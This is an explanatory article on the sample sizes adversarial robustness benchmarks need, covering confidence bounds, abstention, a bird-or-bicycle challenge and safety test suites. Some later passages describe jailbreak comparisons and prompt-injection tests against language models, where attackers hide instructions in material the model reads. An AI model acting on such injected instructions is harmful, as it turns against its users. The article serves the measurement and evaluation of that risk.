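# How many test examples an adversarial robustness benchmark needs to support its claim

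## What a robustness challenge with a pass mark asks of a model

An adversarial robustness benchmark measures how often a machine learning model makes mistakes on inputs that someone has chosen or altered to cause them. Such an input is an adversarial example if the model gets it wrong although its correct label is clear to people. Some benchmarks are public challenges with a pass mark, the observed result a model must reach for the organisers to declare it successful. The mark is often 100%, or close to it, on hundreds or thousands of adversarial examples. People tend to draw conclusions from a pass about inputs outside the test set as well. How well the test supports those conclusions depends on how many examples it holds and how the organisers count them.

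Adversarial examples are easy to make. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) lists several ways to fool an image classifier that does well on ordinary photographs: an attacker can search for tiny changes to the pixels, rotate or shift the picture, or try many pictures until one fails. The model often reports high confidence in the wrong label, so users cannot protect themselves by trusting only its confident predictions. In a robustness challenge, a model submitted as hard to fool is called a defence, and the people who try to fool it are called attackers.

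### Abstention, coverage and the selective error rate

A model that must label every input has no way to signal uncertainty. Brown and colleagues give the example of a home assistant that interprets what it hears as a request to text a sensitive message to an unintended recipient. If it is unsure, it can ask for confirmation. Abstaining, or declining to label an input, similarly lets a model signal uncertainty in a test. Not every challenge permits this. Under the rules of AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Robust Model Track)*, a legitimate input that a model left unclassified counted as a success for the attacker.

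Most classifiers produce a score for each possible label, and the simplest way to let a model abstain is to have it answer only when its top score is above a set threshold. Coverage is the share of all inputs that the model answers, and the selective error rate is the share of answered inputs that it gets wrong. A model that is given 1,000 images, answers 800 and mislabels 4 of those has a coverage of 80% and a selective error rate of 4/800, or 0.5%. A scoreboard would show this as 99.5% accuracy at 80% coverage, with the 200 unanswered images left out of the accuracy figure.

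Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the confidence scores are informative, the selective error rate too, so each model has a curve of error against coverage. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv) summarises the curve in one number by averaging the selective error over every threshold that occurs in the test data. A challenge with a pass mark instead uses one point on the curve. It has to fix that point in advance, because a selective error rate means little without its coverage. A model could reach 0% error by answering only the input it is surest of.

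### Error counts and confidence bounds

Organisers want to know the true error rate, meaning the share of errors among all the answered inputs that their way of making examples could have produced. What they get is a count of errors among the inputs that they did produce. Suppose they draw those inputs independently and at random. Each answered input is then a trial with the same chance $p$ of an error, where $p$ is the true selective error rate. (The inputs may differ in difficulty. Since the draw is random, only the average matters.) The number of errors $K$ among $n$ answered inputs follows the binomial distribution:

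$$P(K=k)=\binom{n}{k}\,p^{k}(1-p)^{n-k}$$

Here $p^{k}(1-p)^{n-k}$ is the chance of one particular pattern of $k$ errors and $n-k$ correct answers, and the binomial coefficient in front of it is the number of such patterns. The number of errors has mean $np$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{np(1-p)}$.

A defence with a true error rate of 0.5% makes 4 errors on average over 800 answered inputs, with a standard deviation of about 2. If the organisers repeatedly tested the unchanged defence on fresh sets of the same size, it would score exactly 99.5% only about one time in five, and it would make no errors about one time in 55.

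To compute a confidence bound, a tester works backwards from the error count to the true error rates that could plausibly have produced it. If a model makes 4 errors on 800 examples, a true rate of 0.5% is plausible because it would produce four errors on average. A true rate of 1.14% would produce about nine errors on average, and four or fewer in only 5% of tests. Higher rates would produce four or fewer even less often, so the tester reports 1.14% as the 95% upper confidence bound. With no errors in 800, the same method gives a bound of 0.37%.

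The 95% means that, whatever the true error rate is, a bound computed this way will be at or above it in at least 95% of repeated tests. It does not follow that a particular defence with a bound of 0.37% has a 95% probability of a true rate below 0.37%, because that probability also depends on how good defences were likely to be before anyone tested them.

For example, suppose the organisers want a pass to mean, with 95% confidence, that a defence answers at least 80% of inputs and errs on at most 0.1% of those it answers. The 0.1% is their error ceiling, the highest true error rate that the claim permits. Now suppose 100 research groups submit defences whose true error rates are all just above 0.1%, and the organisers pass each one whose upper bound on the error rate is at or below the ceiling. Up to about five will pass by luck. These are all false passes, so the probability that a passing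 defence in this batch meets the claim is zero, even though the method works as it should.

Even a perfect model gets a high bound on a small test, so a bound above the ceiling is not evidence of a bad defence. The calculation accounts only for chance in which test examples were drawn. It does not account for wrong labels, near-duplicate images or attackers who use other methods.

### The Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge

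A contest that researchers at Google Brain launched in September 2018 with Paul Christiano of OpenAI is a good example, because its rules let a model abstain but allow no errors when it answers. *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, 2018) presented the contest as a way to encourage and measure progress towards models that make no confident mistakes.

The task is to tell birds from bicycles. A defence receives an image and returns "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". Brown and colleagues chose the task because people can do it reliably on any image, ordinary machine learning can reach perfect accuracy on a random test set, and hand-written rules cannot solve it. The photographs come from OpenImages, a large public collection.

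Earlier contests had mostly limited attackers to small changes, which has a practical advantage. A slightly changed picture of a bird is still a picture of a bird, so nobody has to label it again. The "unrestricted" in the challenge's name means that attackers may submit any image of a bird or a bicycle, including new photographs, 3D renderings, composites and the output of generative models, so somebody has to decide what each image shows. The organisers planned to give every submission to at least three paid human judges and to accept it only if the judges were unanimous. Each judge had to be certain that the image contained one of the two objects and not the other. Brown and Olsson mention a bird riding a bicycle as an image that the organisers would reject. The object also had to be a real bird or bicycle, not a toy or a drawing, and to fill at least half of the image with no part cut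 off or hidden.

Such strict labelling makes an error hard to dispute, which is necessary when a single error decides the result. But it also means that passing is evidence of robustness only on clear pictures of large, complete birds and bicycles, not on the pictures that the judges rejected.

In the contest itself, one confident mistake would break a defence. Attackers would have the defence's source code, training code and trained weights, and each team could submit up to 10 images a day. At the end of each week the organisers would publish the attacks and send them to the judges. The first defence to go unbroken for 90 days after a prize had been staked on it would win half of the prize pool, and the other half was set aside for attackers. Before paying, a review board would recheck every image the judges had rejected, in case any was a valid attack. A new entry would also have to withstand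 every previously submitted adversarial example.

A team that submitted as many images as the rules allow could send in 900 over the 90 days. Each would be the best attempt of someone who had studied the model, so the images would not be a random sample, and the binomial calculation does not apply to the contest phase. If no one broke the model in 90 days, that would be a different kind of evidence from a high score on a test set.

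These rules allowed a defence to abstain on every adversarial input, so the organisers planned to check that each entry was of some use by running it on a private eligibility set of clean images. The main text of *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* requires "80% accuracy" on this set, but the detailed proposal in its appendix requires "perfect accuracy on 80%" of it.

The main text and the appendix set different entry requirements. Suppose a model labels all 1,000 photographs in an eligibility set and gets 200 wrong. Its 80% accuracy qualifies it under the main text's wording, even though its selective error rate on clean photographs is 20%. It does not qualify under the appendix's wording, which requires a model to answer at least 800 of the images and make no mistakes on those it answers. Another passage in the appendix limits abstention to 20% of the set but sets no condition on accuracy.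 The appendix's demand for perfect accuracy fits the aim of the contest best, since a model that confidently mislabels clean photographs has already failed at what the organisers wanted. Anyone who borrows the format has to choose whether 80% is the minimum accuracy or the minimum coverage.

Under any of the wordings, a defence might learn to recognise the eligibility images and abstain on everything else, which would make it impossible to break but also useless. The organisers therefore kept the images private and reserved the right to run further tests.

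### The warm-up and its scoreboard

Before the contest came a warm-up against fixed attacks, and this part has the form of a benchmark with a countable test set. Ecosyste.ms' *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, an index entry that reproduces the front page of the project's code repository, gives the sizes:

- 1,000 spatial examples, which the attack finds by trying a grid of rotations and shifts.
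- 1,000 examples from SPSA, an attack that estimates from the model's outputs which pixel changes would hurt it most, and may change each pixel only by a small amount.
- 100 examples from the boundary attack, which sees only the model's final decisions and works its way along the border between "bird" and "bicycle", with a limit on the total change to the image.

The attack methods are fixed, but the altered images differ between defences because each attack adapts to the model it targets. An "example" here is a starting photograph together with an attempt to alter it so that the model misclassifies it. The error rate estimated in the warm-up is how often these attacks, within these limits, succeed against photographs of this kind.

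The scoreboard for the bird-or-bicycle task lists two serious defences and two ordinary image classifiers for comparison. All figures are accuracy at 80% coverage.

| Defence | Date | Clean images | Common corruptions | Spatial | SPSA | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLR_ADV_TRAIN | Dec 2019 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| TRADESv2 | Jan 2019 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.5% | 100.0% | 95.0% |
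| Keras ResNet, undefended | Sept 2018 | 100.0% | 99.2% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| PyTorch ResNet, undefended | Oct 2018 | 98.8% | 74.6% | 49.5% | 2.5% | 8.0% |

The Keras model shows why robustness needs a separate test. It made no errors on clean images at 80% coverage, but the SPSA attack reduced its accuracy to 1.6%.

TRADESv2 came from Hongyang Zhang of Carnegie Mellon University and Xin Li of Lehigh University. It builds on TRADES, a training method that rewards a model for correct labels and for giving similar outputs on an image and slightly altered copies of it. Zhang, Yu and colleagues introduced TRADES in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), where they report bird-or-bicycle accuracy "as high as 95% (at 80% coverage)". That figure matches the scoreboard's weakest column, which also has the fewest examples.

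Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted LLR_ADV_TRAIN, the entry with 100% in every column, in December 2019. Uesato knew the SPSA attack well, as first author of the 2018 paper that the organisers cite for it. With 800 or 1,000 answered inputs, a single error would lower a score to 99.9%, so the 100.0% in the spatial and SPSA columns means that the entry made no errors there.

Brown and colleagues wrote that the contest would start once researchers could "conclusively beat" the fixed attacks in the warm-up, but they did not set a number for this. In practice the pass mark seems to have been 100%. In their status note, the organisers credit only the December 2019 entry with a claim to have solved the warm-up, and TRADESv2, which made a handful of errors, had not been enough to start the contest. Brown and colleagues did not expect a pass to show much. They predicted that many defences would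 do well by overfitting to these attacks, and they wrote a defence a few lines long that stops both pixel attacks.

Attacks on a TRADES model show how much measured accuracy depends on the attack. Zhang and colleagues published the model, trained on the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, and invited anyone to attack it. The model was 95.60% accurate under the simple 1,000-step attack they initially listed. By August 2021, the best submitted attack had reduced this to 92.46%, with the same model and the same limit on pixel changes.

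### How the organisers picked the 80%

The number of errors behind a scoreboard percentage depends on how many inputs the model answered. Taken at face value, 80% coverage means 800 answered inputs in each of the two larger sets and 80 in the boundary set. TRADESv2's 99.5% is then 4 errors in 800, and its 95.0% is 4 errors in 80.

The rule behind the 80% is less clear. Defenders in the contest could use any mechanism for abstaining, but a model in the warm-up had to return two logits, the raw scores for "bird" and "bicycle". This suggests that the organisers' scoring program worked out the abstentions in the warm-up, perhaps by ranking the inputs by confidence and leaving out the lowest fifth. Neither the paper nor the repository's front page states the rule, though, and two figures on the scoreboard do not fit the simplest version of it. With exactly 80 answered inputs, accuracy can only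 move in steps of 1.25 percentage points, so three correct answers make 3.75% and four make 5%. The undefended models' boundary scores of 4.0% and 8.0% fall between these steps, but they would fit 4 and 8 correct answers out of 100.

One possible explanation is that the program fixed its confidence threshold on clean images and then applied it to the attacked ones, in which case the number of answers would vary from model to model. Another is that those two early entries faced a different number of boundary-attack examples. If the 80% applies within each column, a defence must answer most of the attacked images, whereas the contest rules would have let it abstain on all of them. The figures of 800 and 80 are the natural reading of the scoreboard, but they remain uncertain because it did not show the number of answered inputs beside each percentage.

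### What became of the contest

The contest phase appears never to have opened. In an April 2020 status note, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, the organisers wrote that they were verifying the December 2019 entry with their advisory board and preparing to launch the full contest. The repository moved at some point from Google's account to that of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. Its code last changed on 17 September 2020, and a more recent listing, Good First Issue's *unrestricted adversarial examples*, still gives that date. There is no sign of a staked defence or a 90-day count, and the organisers do not seem to have explained publicly why they stopped.

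So the warm-up, meant as a rehearsal, produced the challenge's only results. Its best entry made no errors on the inputs it answered. But a defence that is wrong on 1% of the inputs it answers, ten times the 0.1% ceiling in the example above, would also have about a 45% chance of making no errors on 80 boundary-attack examples. A score of 100% on such a set therefore doesn't show that a defence's true error rate is below the ceiling.

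## Stating the claim before counting examples

Before organisers can work out how many examples they need, they have to decide exactly what the error rate will measure. "At most 0.1% errors" could refer to different images, attacks and definitions of an error, and the same model's measured rate can be many times higher under one reading than another. If organisers settle these questions after the test, they can pick whichever reading the defence passes. Organisers also need an error ceiling and a confidence level, and both should depend on how people will use the model.

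### The population of inputs and attacks

The population is everything the error rate describes, including inputs nobody has made yet. In the bird-or-bicycle warm-up, it consists of clear photographs of birds and bicycles, each altered by one of three attack methods within set limits. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that success rates for attacks on language models also estimate a quantity in some population. They recommend that testers define it by stating what counts as success, which goals the attackers have, and what the attackers know and can do.

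The average error rate also depends on the mix of attacks. Suppose each of three attacks supplies a third of the answered inputs. A defence with no errors on two attacks and 0.3% errors on the third averages 0.1%, so it meets a 0.1% ceiling. An attacker who knows this will use only the third attack and succeed on 0.3% of answered inputs, three times the ceiling. If the claim has to hold for every attack separately, each attack needs its own population and set of examples.

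Finding no failures in one population of inputs does not limit the error rate in another unless there is reason to think the two are alike. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the extreme case of a model that fails on only one kind of input, which is almost absent from the test but makes up nearly all the inputs the model receives in use. Kaur also compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. On a scale of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 against each other and 0.057 against the user queries. The benchmark prompts are therefore a poor sample of ordinary use, though they may still resemble real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this.

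### The unit that can fail

A trial can be a single image, prompt or response, or an attack made up of many tries. The choice is easy to overlook with language models, which can give different responses to the same prompt. Kaur's example is a published test of Anthropic's language model Claude 2. The testers sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported four cases in which the model did worse than a fixed refusal. Kaur takes these to be four prompts, or 1.2% of the total. But users receive responses, and the published figures do not give the error rate per response. If one bad response was enough to count against a prompt, then between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 responses were bad, or 0.24% to 1.2%.

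Chouldechova and colleagues found a larger discrepancy in a published comparison of two jailbreaks, which are methods of getting a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. One method succeeded on 89% of requests and the other on 31%, but the first sampled 392 responses to each request and kept the most promising, while the second sampled only one. A request with a 1% chance of success on each independent try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the two percentages don't show which method is better.

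When an attacker adapts each try to the result of the last, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, even if it contains a hundred prompts. A second trial starts again with a different person or random seed and no shared information. The warm-up similarly counts each attempt to alter a photograph as one example, however often the attack queries the model.

### What counts as an error

Brown and colleagues define an error as a confident label that contradicts the judges' unanimous one. Errors are harder to define when the question is whether a response is harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 prompts that another team had written to elicit violations of AI providers' rules. One is a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Before applying any jailbreak, that team had scored 31% to 52% of the prompts as successful attacks, depending on the model. But a model can answer many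 of these prompts without breaking any reasonable reading of the rules, so the score doesn't measure the rate of harmful behaviour. A stricter or looser scoring rule would also change the score even if the model stayed the same, so organisers need to set the rule, including how to treat borderline cases, before they see any results.

### Errors among all inputs and among answered inputs

When a model can abstain, people often confuse two error rates. The selective error rate is the share of answered inputs that the model gets wrong. Multiplying it by the coverage, which is the share of inputs the model answers, gives the wrong answers as a share of all inputs. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) calls the first rate selective risk and the second generalized risk.

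A model with 80% coverage and a selective error rate of 0.1% answers 80,000 of 100,000 inputs and gets 80 of them wrong. Those 80 errors are 0.1% of the answered inputs but 0.08% of all inputs.

The selective error rate suits a claim about how far to trust an answer the model has given. Traub and colleagues mention a patient who has received a prediction from a medical system and wants to know the risk that it is wrong. The share of all inputs that get a wrong answer suits a claim about the whole system, such as how many wrong answers a hospital should expect from its next 100,000 scans.

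A defence can reduce the share of all inputs it gets wrong by abstaining, which makes that share a flawed pass mark. A model that answers 1% of inputs and gets 5% of those wrong makes errors on only 0.05% of all inputs. The running example therefore limits the selective error rate, which is the share of answered inputs the model gets wrong, and also sets a minimum coverage.

The denominator matters even when models don't abstain. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers to block story continuations in which a character gets hurt. Their best classifiers missed 2 of the 2,447 injurious passages in a test set of 100,033. That is 0.08% of the injurious passages but 0.002% of the whole set. The second figure is so low mainly because few passages were injurious.

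### Deriving the error ceiling from use

The error ceiling should depend on how many chances the model will have to fail and how much risk its users can accept. Suppose each try produces an error with probability $p$, independently of the others. All $k$ tries then fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so an attacker succeeds at least once with probability

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

| Error rate per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries | 10,000 tries |
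|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| One in a million | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

Organisers find the ceiling by choosing the largest acceptable risk $r$ and solving for $p$, which gives $p = 1-(1-r)^{1/k}$. For small risks this is close to $r/k$. Keeping the risk below 1% over 10,000 tries requires an error rate of about one in a million. A ceiling of 0.1% keeps the risk below 1% for at most ten tries, which might suit a service that locks people out after a few failures, or one where a wrong answer is easy to correct.

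Here $p$ is the chance of an error on each input the attacker submits, so abstentions lower it. With 80% coverage and a selective error rate of 0.1%, $p$ is 0.08%, and the risk over 1,000 submitted inputs is 55%. If the model answers all 1,000, the risk is the 63% shown in the table.

In large deployments, the maximum acceptable error rate can be far too low for a test of ordinary size to check. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. Ziegler and colleagues consider settings where even one failure could be catastrophic, and where people might check tens of thousands of outputs in training but could not check hundreds of millions in use. Keeping the risk of any failure below 1% over 100 million outputs would require an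 error rate of about one in ten billion.

### When tries are not independent

The formula is correct when each try is a fresh random draw from the population. It fails if an attacker keeps sending the same image to a classifier that always gives the same output for that image, because every try will have the same result.

It can also fail when an attacker makes many tries at the same target, because some targets are much weaker than others. In July 2026, Anthropic reported per-try and per-scenario success rates for prompt injection against its model Claude Opus 5. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads during a task. With the model's extended thinking on and additional safeguards off, an automated attacker made 200 tries at each of 40 coding scenarios, and 0.56% of the tries succeeded. If every try had independently had that chance of success,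 the attacker would have broken about 27 scenarios, but it broke 13.

The difference was larger in 14 scenarios where the model operated a computer through its graphical interface. The attacker succeeded on 0.54% of tries. If the tries had been independent, the attacker would have broken about nine scenarios, but all the successes came in one, at about 15 in 200 tries, or 7.5%. For a scenario picked at random, the formula greatly overstates the risk from 200 tries. But an attacker who knows which scenario is weak has about a 54% chance of success within ten tries, whereas the formula gives 5% at the average rate.

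Two models with the same average error rate can differ in how well they withstand repeated tries. Chouldechova and colleagues showed this by sampling many responses from two Llama 2 models to each of 100 harmful requests. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% under most settings. But the chance of at least one success in 49 responses rose under settings that made the output more random, because some requests that had almost no chance of success now had a small one.

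Jones and colleagues allow for such differences by giving each query its own probability $p_i$. The risk over $n$ queries is then

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

Calculating the risk of repeated tries from the initial error rate assumes that the attacker doesn't learn from failed tries. An attacker who does learn may become more likely to succeed with each try, and the calculation will then understate the risk. If the claim concerns repeated tries at one target, organisers can count each series of tries as one unit and set the error ceiling for the series.

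### Choosing the confidence level

At 95% confidence, a defence whose error rate exceeds the ceiling has at most a 5% chance of passing. Kaur derives the required strength of evidence from the losses caused by the two kinds of mistake. Let $L$ be the loss from accepting an unsafe model divided by the loss from needlessly delaying a safe one, and let $O$ be the odds, before the test, that the model is unsafe. A clean result justifies acceptance if an unsafe model is at most $1/(LO)$ times as likely as a safe one to produce it.

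If safe models nearly always pass and a submitted model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, the confidence required depends on how much worse it is to pass an unsafe model than to fail a safe one. If it is 20 times as bad, the chance of a false pass should be at most about 1/20, which corresponds to 95% confidence. If it is 100 times as bad, the benchmark needs 99% confidence. If organisers expect nine in ten submitted defences to be unsafe, a factor of 20 requires about 99.4%.

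### What counting can and cannot establish

When people call a model robust, they may mean that its average error rate is low on a defined distribution, such as photographs of birds and bicycles rotated by random angles. Organisers can test this by drawing examples at random and counting the errors.

A robustness claim may instead mean that the model withstands a list of attacks. Counting test examples can support this claim too, if the attacked photographs are a random sample of those it covers. If the list consists of finished images and the model always gives the same output for the same image, testers can run the whole list and need no confidence bound, but the result applies only to those images. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give "a false sense of security", because a model that withstands them may still be vulnerable to new ones.

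A much stronger claim is that no attacker could find an error in the model, which is what Brown and colleagues wanted from the winner of their contest. A single error disproves this claim, but it can't be proved by any number of correct answers, because a test set can miss rare errors. If the error rate were one in a billion, a test set would almost never include an error, but someone searching for one might still find it. Willison (2026), a software developer, similarly argued that 6,000 failed prompt injections don't guarantee that a more sophisticated attack would fail.

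### The running example in full

The running example makes a claim about listed attacks, with these choices:

| Choice | Running example |
|---|---|
| Population | Clear photographs of birds and bicycles, altered by listed attacks in fixed proportions and within fixed limits |
| Unit | One photograph with one attempt to alter it |
| Error | A "bird" or "bicycle" answer that contradicts the judges' unanimous label |
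| Rate | Errors as a share of answered inputs |
| Error ceiling | 0.1% |
| Confidence level | 95% |
| Coverage | At least 80% of the altered photographs |

Because the coverage requirement applies to the altered photographs, a defence cannot pass by abstaining whenever it detects an attack. A defence exactly at both limits gives wrong answers on 0.08% of all inputs, and one that answers everything may get up to 0.1% wrong.

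MLCommons, an industry consortium, also uses a 0.1% threshold in AILuminate, its safety benchmark for language models. A system earns the grade "Excellent" only if no more than 0.1% of its responses break the benchmark's rules. According to MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, no system earned that grade in version 1.0 of the safety benchmark or in the jailbreak version.

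## How many examples a perfect score needs

The strictest pass mark is a perfect score, which a defence reaches only by getting every answered input right. Suppose the organisers draw the inputs independently and the defence's true error rate is $p$. It gets one input right with probability $1-p$, two in a row with probability $(1-p)^2$, and all $n$ with probability

$$(1-p)^n$$

At 95% confidence, a defence whose true error rate is above the ceiling may pass at most 5% of the time. Worse defences pass less often, so the organisers only need to check a defence right at the ceiling. They set $p$ to the ceiling and look for the smallest $n$ with $(1-p)^n \le 0.05$. Taking logarithms turns this into $n\ln(1-p)\le\ln(0.05)$. Since $\ln(1-p)$ is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

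$$n \ge \frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For a ceiling of 0.1%, the right-hand side is 2,994.2, so the running example needs 2,995 answered inputs without an error. For 99% confidence, 0.01 replaces 0.05 in the formula.

| Error ceiling | Answered inputs, 95% confidence | Answered inputs, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 460,515 |

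Lowering the ceiling tenfold requires ten times as many examples, while raising confidence from 95% to 99% requires only about 54% more. These counts include only the inputs the defence answers, so the organisers must prepare more images if it abstains on some.

Looser claims need fewer test examples. *CORE-RL* (2026) applies the same formula to reinforcement-learning policies, which are programs that learn from rewards how to act. About 45 episodes without a failure are enough to show, with 90% confidence, that a policy's failure rate is at most 5%.

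### The rule of three

Someone who reads about a perfect score already knows $n$ and wants the error rates that it rules out. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* solves the equation this way round for small medical trials. After $n$ patients without an adverse event, the upper confidence bound is

$$1-\alpha^{1/n}$$

where $\alpha$ is 0.05 for 95% confidence. This is the exact binomial bound (the Clopper-Pearson bound) for the case of no errors.

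The bound is about $3/n$, because the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. Its usual source is *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, a 1983 medical journal article by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand, but *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975 and calls its origin unknown.

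The shortcut slightly overestimates the ceiling. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) gives an example with 20 patients, where the shortcut gives 15% and the exact value is 14%. For a ceiling of 0.1%, the shortcut requires 3,000 examples instead of 2,995.

Eypasch and colleagues wrote for surgeons who reported keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. They applied the rule to published series of appendix and gallbladder removals in which no patient had died or lost a limb through injury to a major blood vessel. The upper bounds on the risk ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the size of the series.

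Whether a perfect score is good enough depends on the highest error rate the test tolerates. In a control test in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for evaluating AI systems, none of 20 components wrongly crossed the evaluator's signal threshold. The upper bound on the false-positive rate was 13.9%, which counted as "safety confirmed" because the protocol's tolerance, fixed in advance, was 20%. The paper notes that this result does not rule out false positives. With a tolerance of 0.1%, the test would need about 3,000 components.

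A language model can answer a prompt safely several times and still fail on it later. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) reports a test in which Qwen and Gemma each answered 5,694 prompts five times. Five safe responses to a prompt still leave an upper bound of 45% on its failure rate. With 150 responses per prompt, 790 of the 4,923 prompts (16.0%) that had five safe responses from Qwen produced at least one unsafe response. For Gemma, 214 of 5,610 did (3.8%).

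The overall share of unsafe responses barely changed, going from 7.50% to 7.54% for Qwen and staying at 0.63% for Gemma. Five responses per prompt had been more than enough to estimate the average over all prompts, because they added up to more than 28,000 responses, but they were far too few to support a claim about any single prompt.

### What the warm-up's perfect scores support

If the warm-up's scoring covered 80% of each set, LLR_ADV_TRAIN answered 800 inputs each for the spatial and SPSA attacks and 80 for the boundary attack. Its perfect scores then put an upper bound on its error rate of about 0.37% against each of the first two attacks and about 3.7% against the boundary attack.

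The doubt about how the organisers scored abstentions makes little difference to the bounds, which would be 0.30% and 3.0% if the percentages covered every example.

None of these results would support the running example's claim. A defence with a true error rate of 0.1% has a 45% chance of a perfect score on 800 answered inputs and a 92% chance on 80. The organisers would have needed almost four times as many spatial and SPSA examples, and 37 times as many boundary attack examples, to lower the bound to 0.1% for each attack separately.

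Adding the columns gives 1,680 answered inputs without an error and a bound of 0.18%. The bound is still too high, and it applies to a mixture in which only about one input in 20 comes from the boundary attack. It also assumes that the three sets are independent, which they may not be if the attacks started from the same photographs.

### False passes on existing benchmarks

Kaur used the same formula to calculate how often a model with a given failure rate would get through existing safety benchmarks without a single failure. A model that fails on 0.1% of harmful requests has a 59.4% chance of doing so on AdvBench, a widely used collection of 520 such requests, and a 73.1% chance on StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts.

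| True failure rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

Of the eight suites that Kaur examined, seven have at least 299 prompts, so a perfect score on any of those seven would support a ceiling of 1%. None has the 2,995 prompts needed to support a ceiling of 0.1%. The largest, with 2,100, is a subset of SafetyBench, which asks multiple-choice questions about safety and doesn't try to provoke harmful behaviour.

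Kaur took only the number of prompts from each suite and assumed the failure rates, so these percentages show what the suites could detect, not how any model performed. The calculation also assumes that every prompt is independent, so it overstates what a suite can detect when many of its prompts are variations on a few templates.

### How much a clean result should change anyone's mind

The false-pass probability describes only what a bad model would do. A clean result is informative if a good model would produce it much more often than a bad one, and Kaur measures this with a likelihood ratio. Let $p_u$ be a failure rate that counts as unsafe and $p_s$ a lower rate that counts as safe. The likelihood ratio for a clean result is the probability of that result at the unsafe rate divided by its probability at the safe rate:

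$$\Lambda_0=\left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n$$

Multiplying the odds that the model is unsafe by this ratio gives the odds after the test. Kaur sets the safe rate at half the unsafe one, because safety reports most often claim a 50% reduction. With 520 prompts and rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely would lower the probability of the unsafe one from 50% to 44%.

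A test with no failures is weaker evidence when failures are rarer, because the safe and unsafe models both produce that result nearly every time. The table shows this for 520 prompts. Its last column gives the likelihood ratio for a test with exactly one failure.

| Unsafe and safe rates | Clean result if unsafe | Clean result if safe | Ratio, clean result | Ratio, one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
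| 1% and 0.5% | 0.5% | 7.4% | 0.073 | 0.15 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 59.4% | 77.1% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 94.9% | 97.4% | 0.97 | 1.95 |

Kaur also works out how many clean trials a tester needs before making claims of different strengths, again with the safe rate at half the unsafe one:

| What a clean result achieves | Unsafe rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the odds that the model is unsafe | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
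| Keeps the false-pass probability below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Cuts the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cuts the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

A clean result on AdvBench would therefore cut the odds of a 1% failure rate, relative to a 0.5% rate, more than tenfold, which Kaur calls a substantial claim. But even 0.5% is five times the running example's ceiling. Kaur takes 100,000 trials as the most anyone could feasibly run to test for rare failures. For rates below about 1.4 in 100,000, even that many clean trials would not halve the odds.

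The 2,995 clean trials that keep false passes below 5% cut the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of only about 4.5, because even a safe model with a 0.05% failure rate has only a 22% chance of getting through them without a failure. If the safe model never fails, $p_s$ is zero, the ratio becomes $(1-p_u)^n$, and the same trials cut the odds twentyfold. With a safe rate of 0.05%, a twentyfold cut takes 5,987 clean trials.

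### When one failure outweighs a clean result

If a model fails once in $n$ trials, the likelihood ratio is

$$\Lambda_1=\frac{p_u}{p_s}\left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^{n-1}$$

The failure doubles the odds that the model is unsafe, because a failure is twice as likely at the unsafe rate. The $n-1$ correct answers then lower the odds. With 520 prompts, an unsafe rate of 0.1% and a safe rate of 0.05%, one failure raises the probability that the model is unsafe from 50% to 61%. A clean result would lower it from 50% to 44%, so the failure is stronger evidence here.

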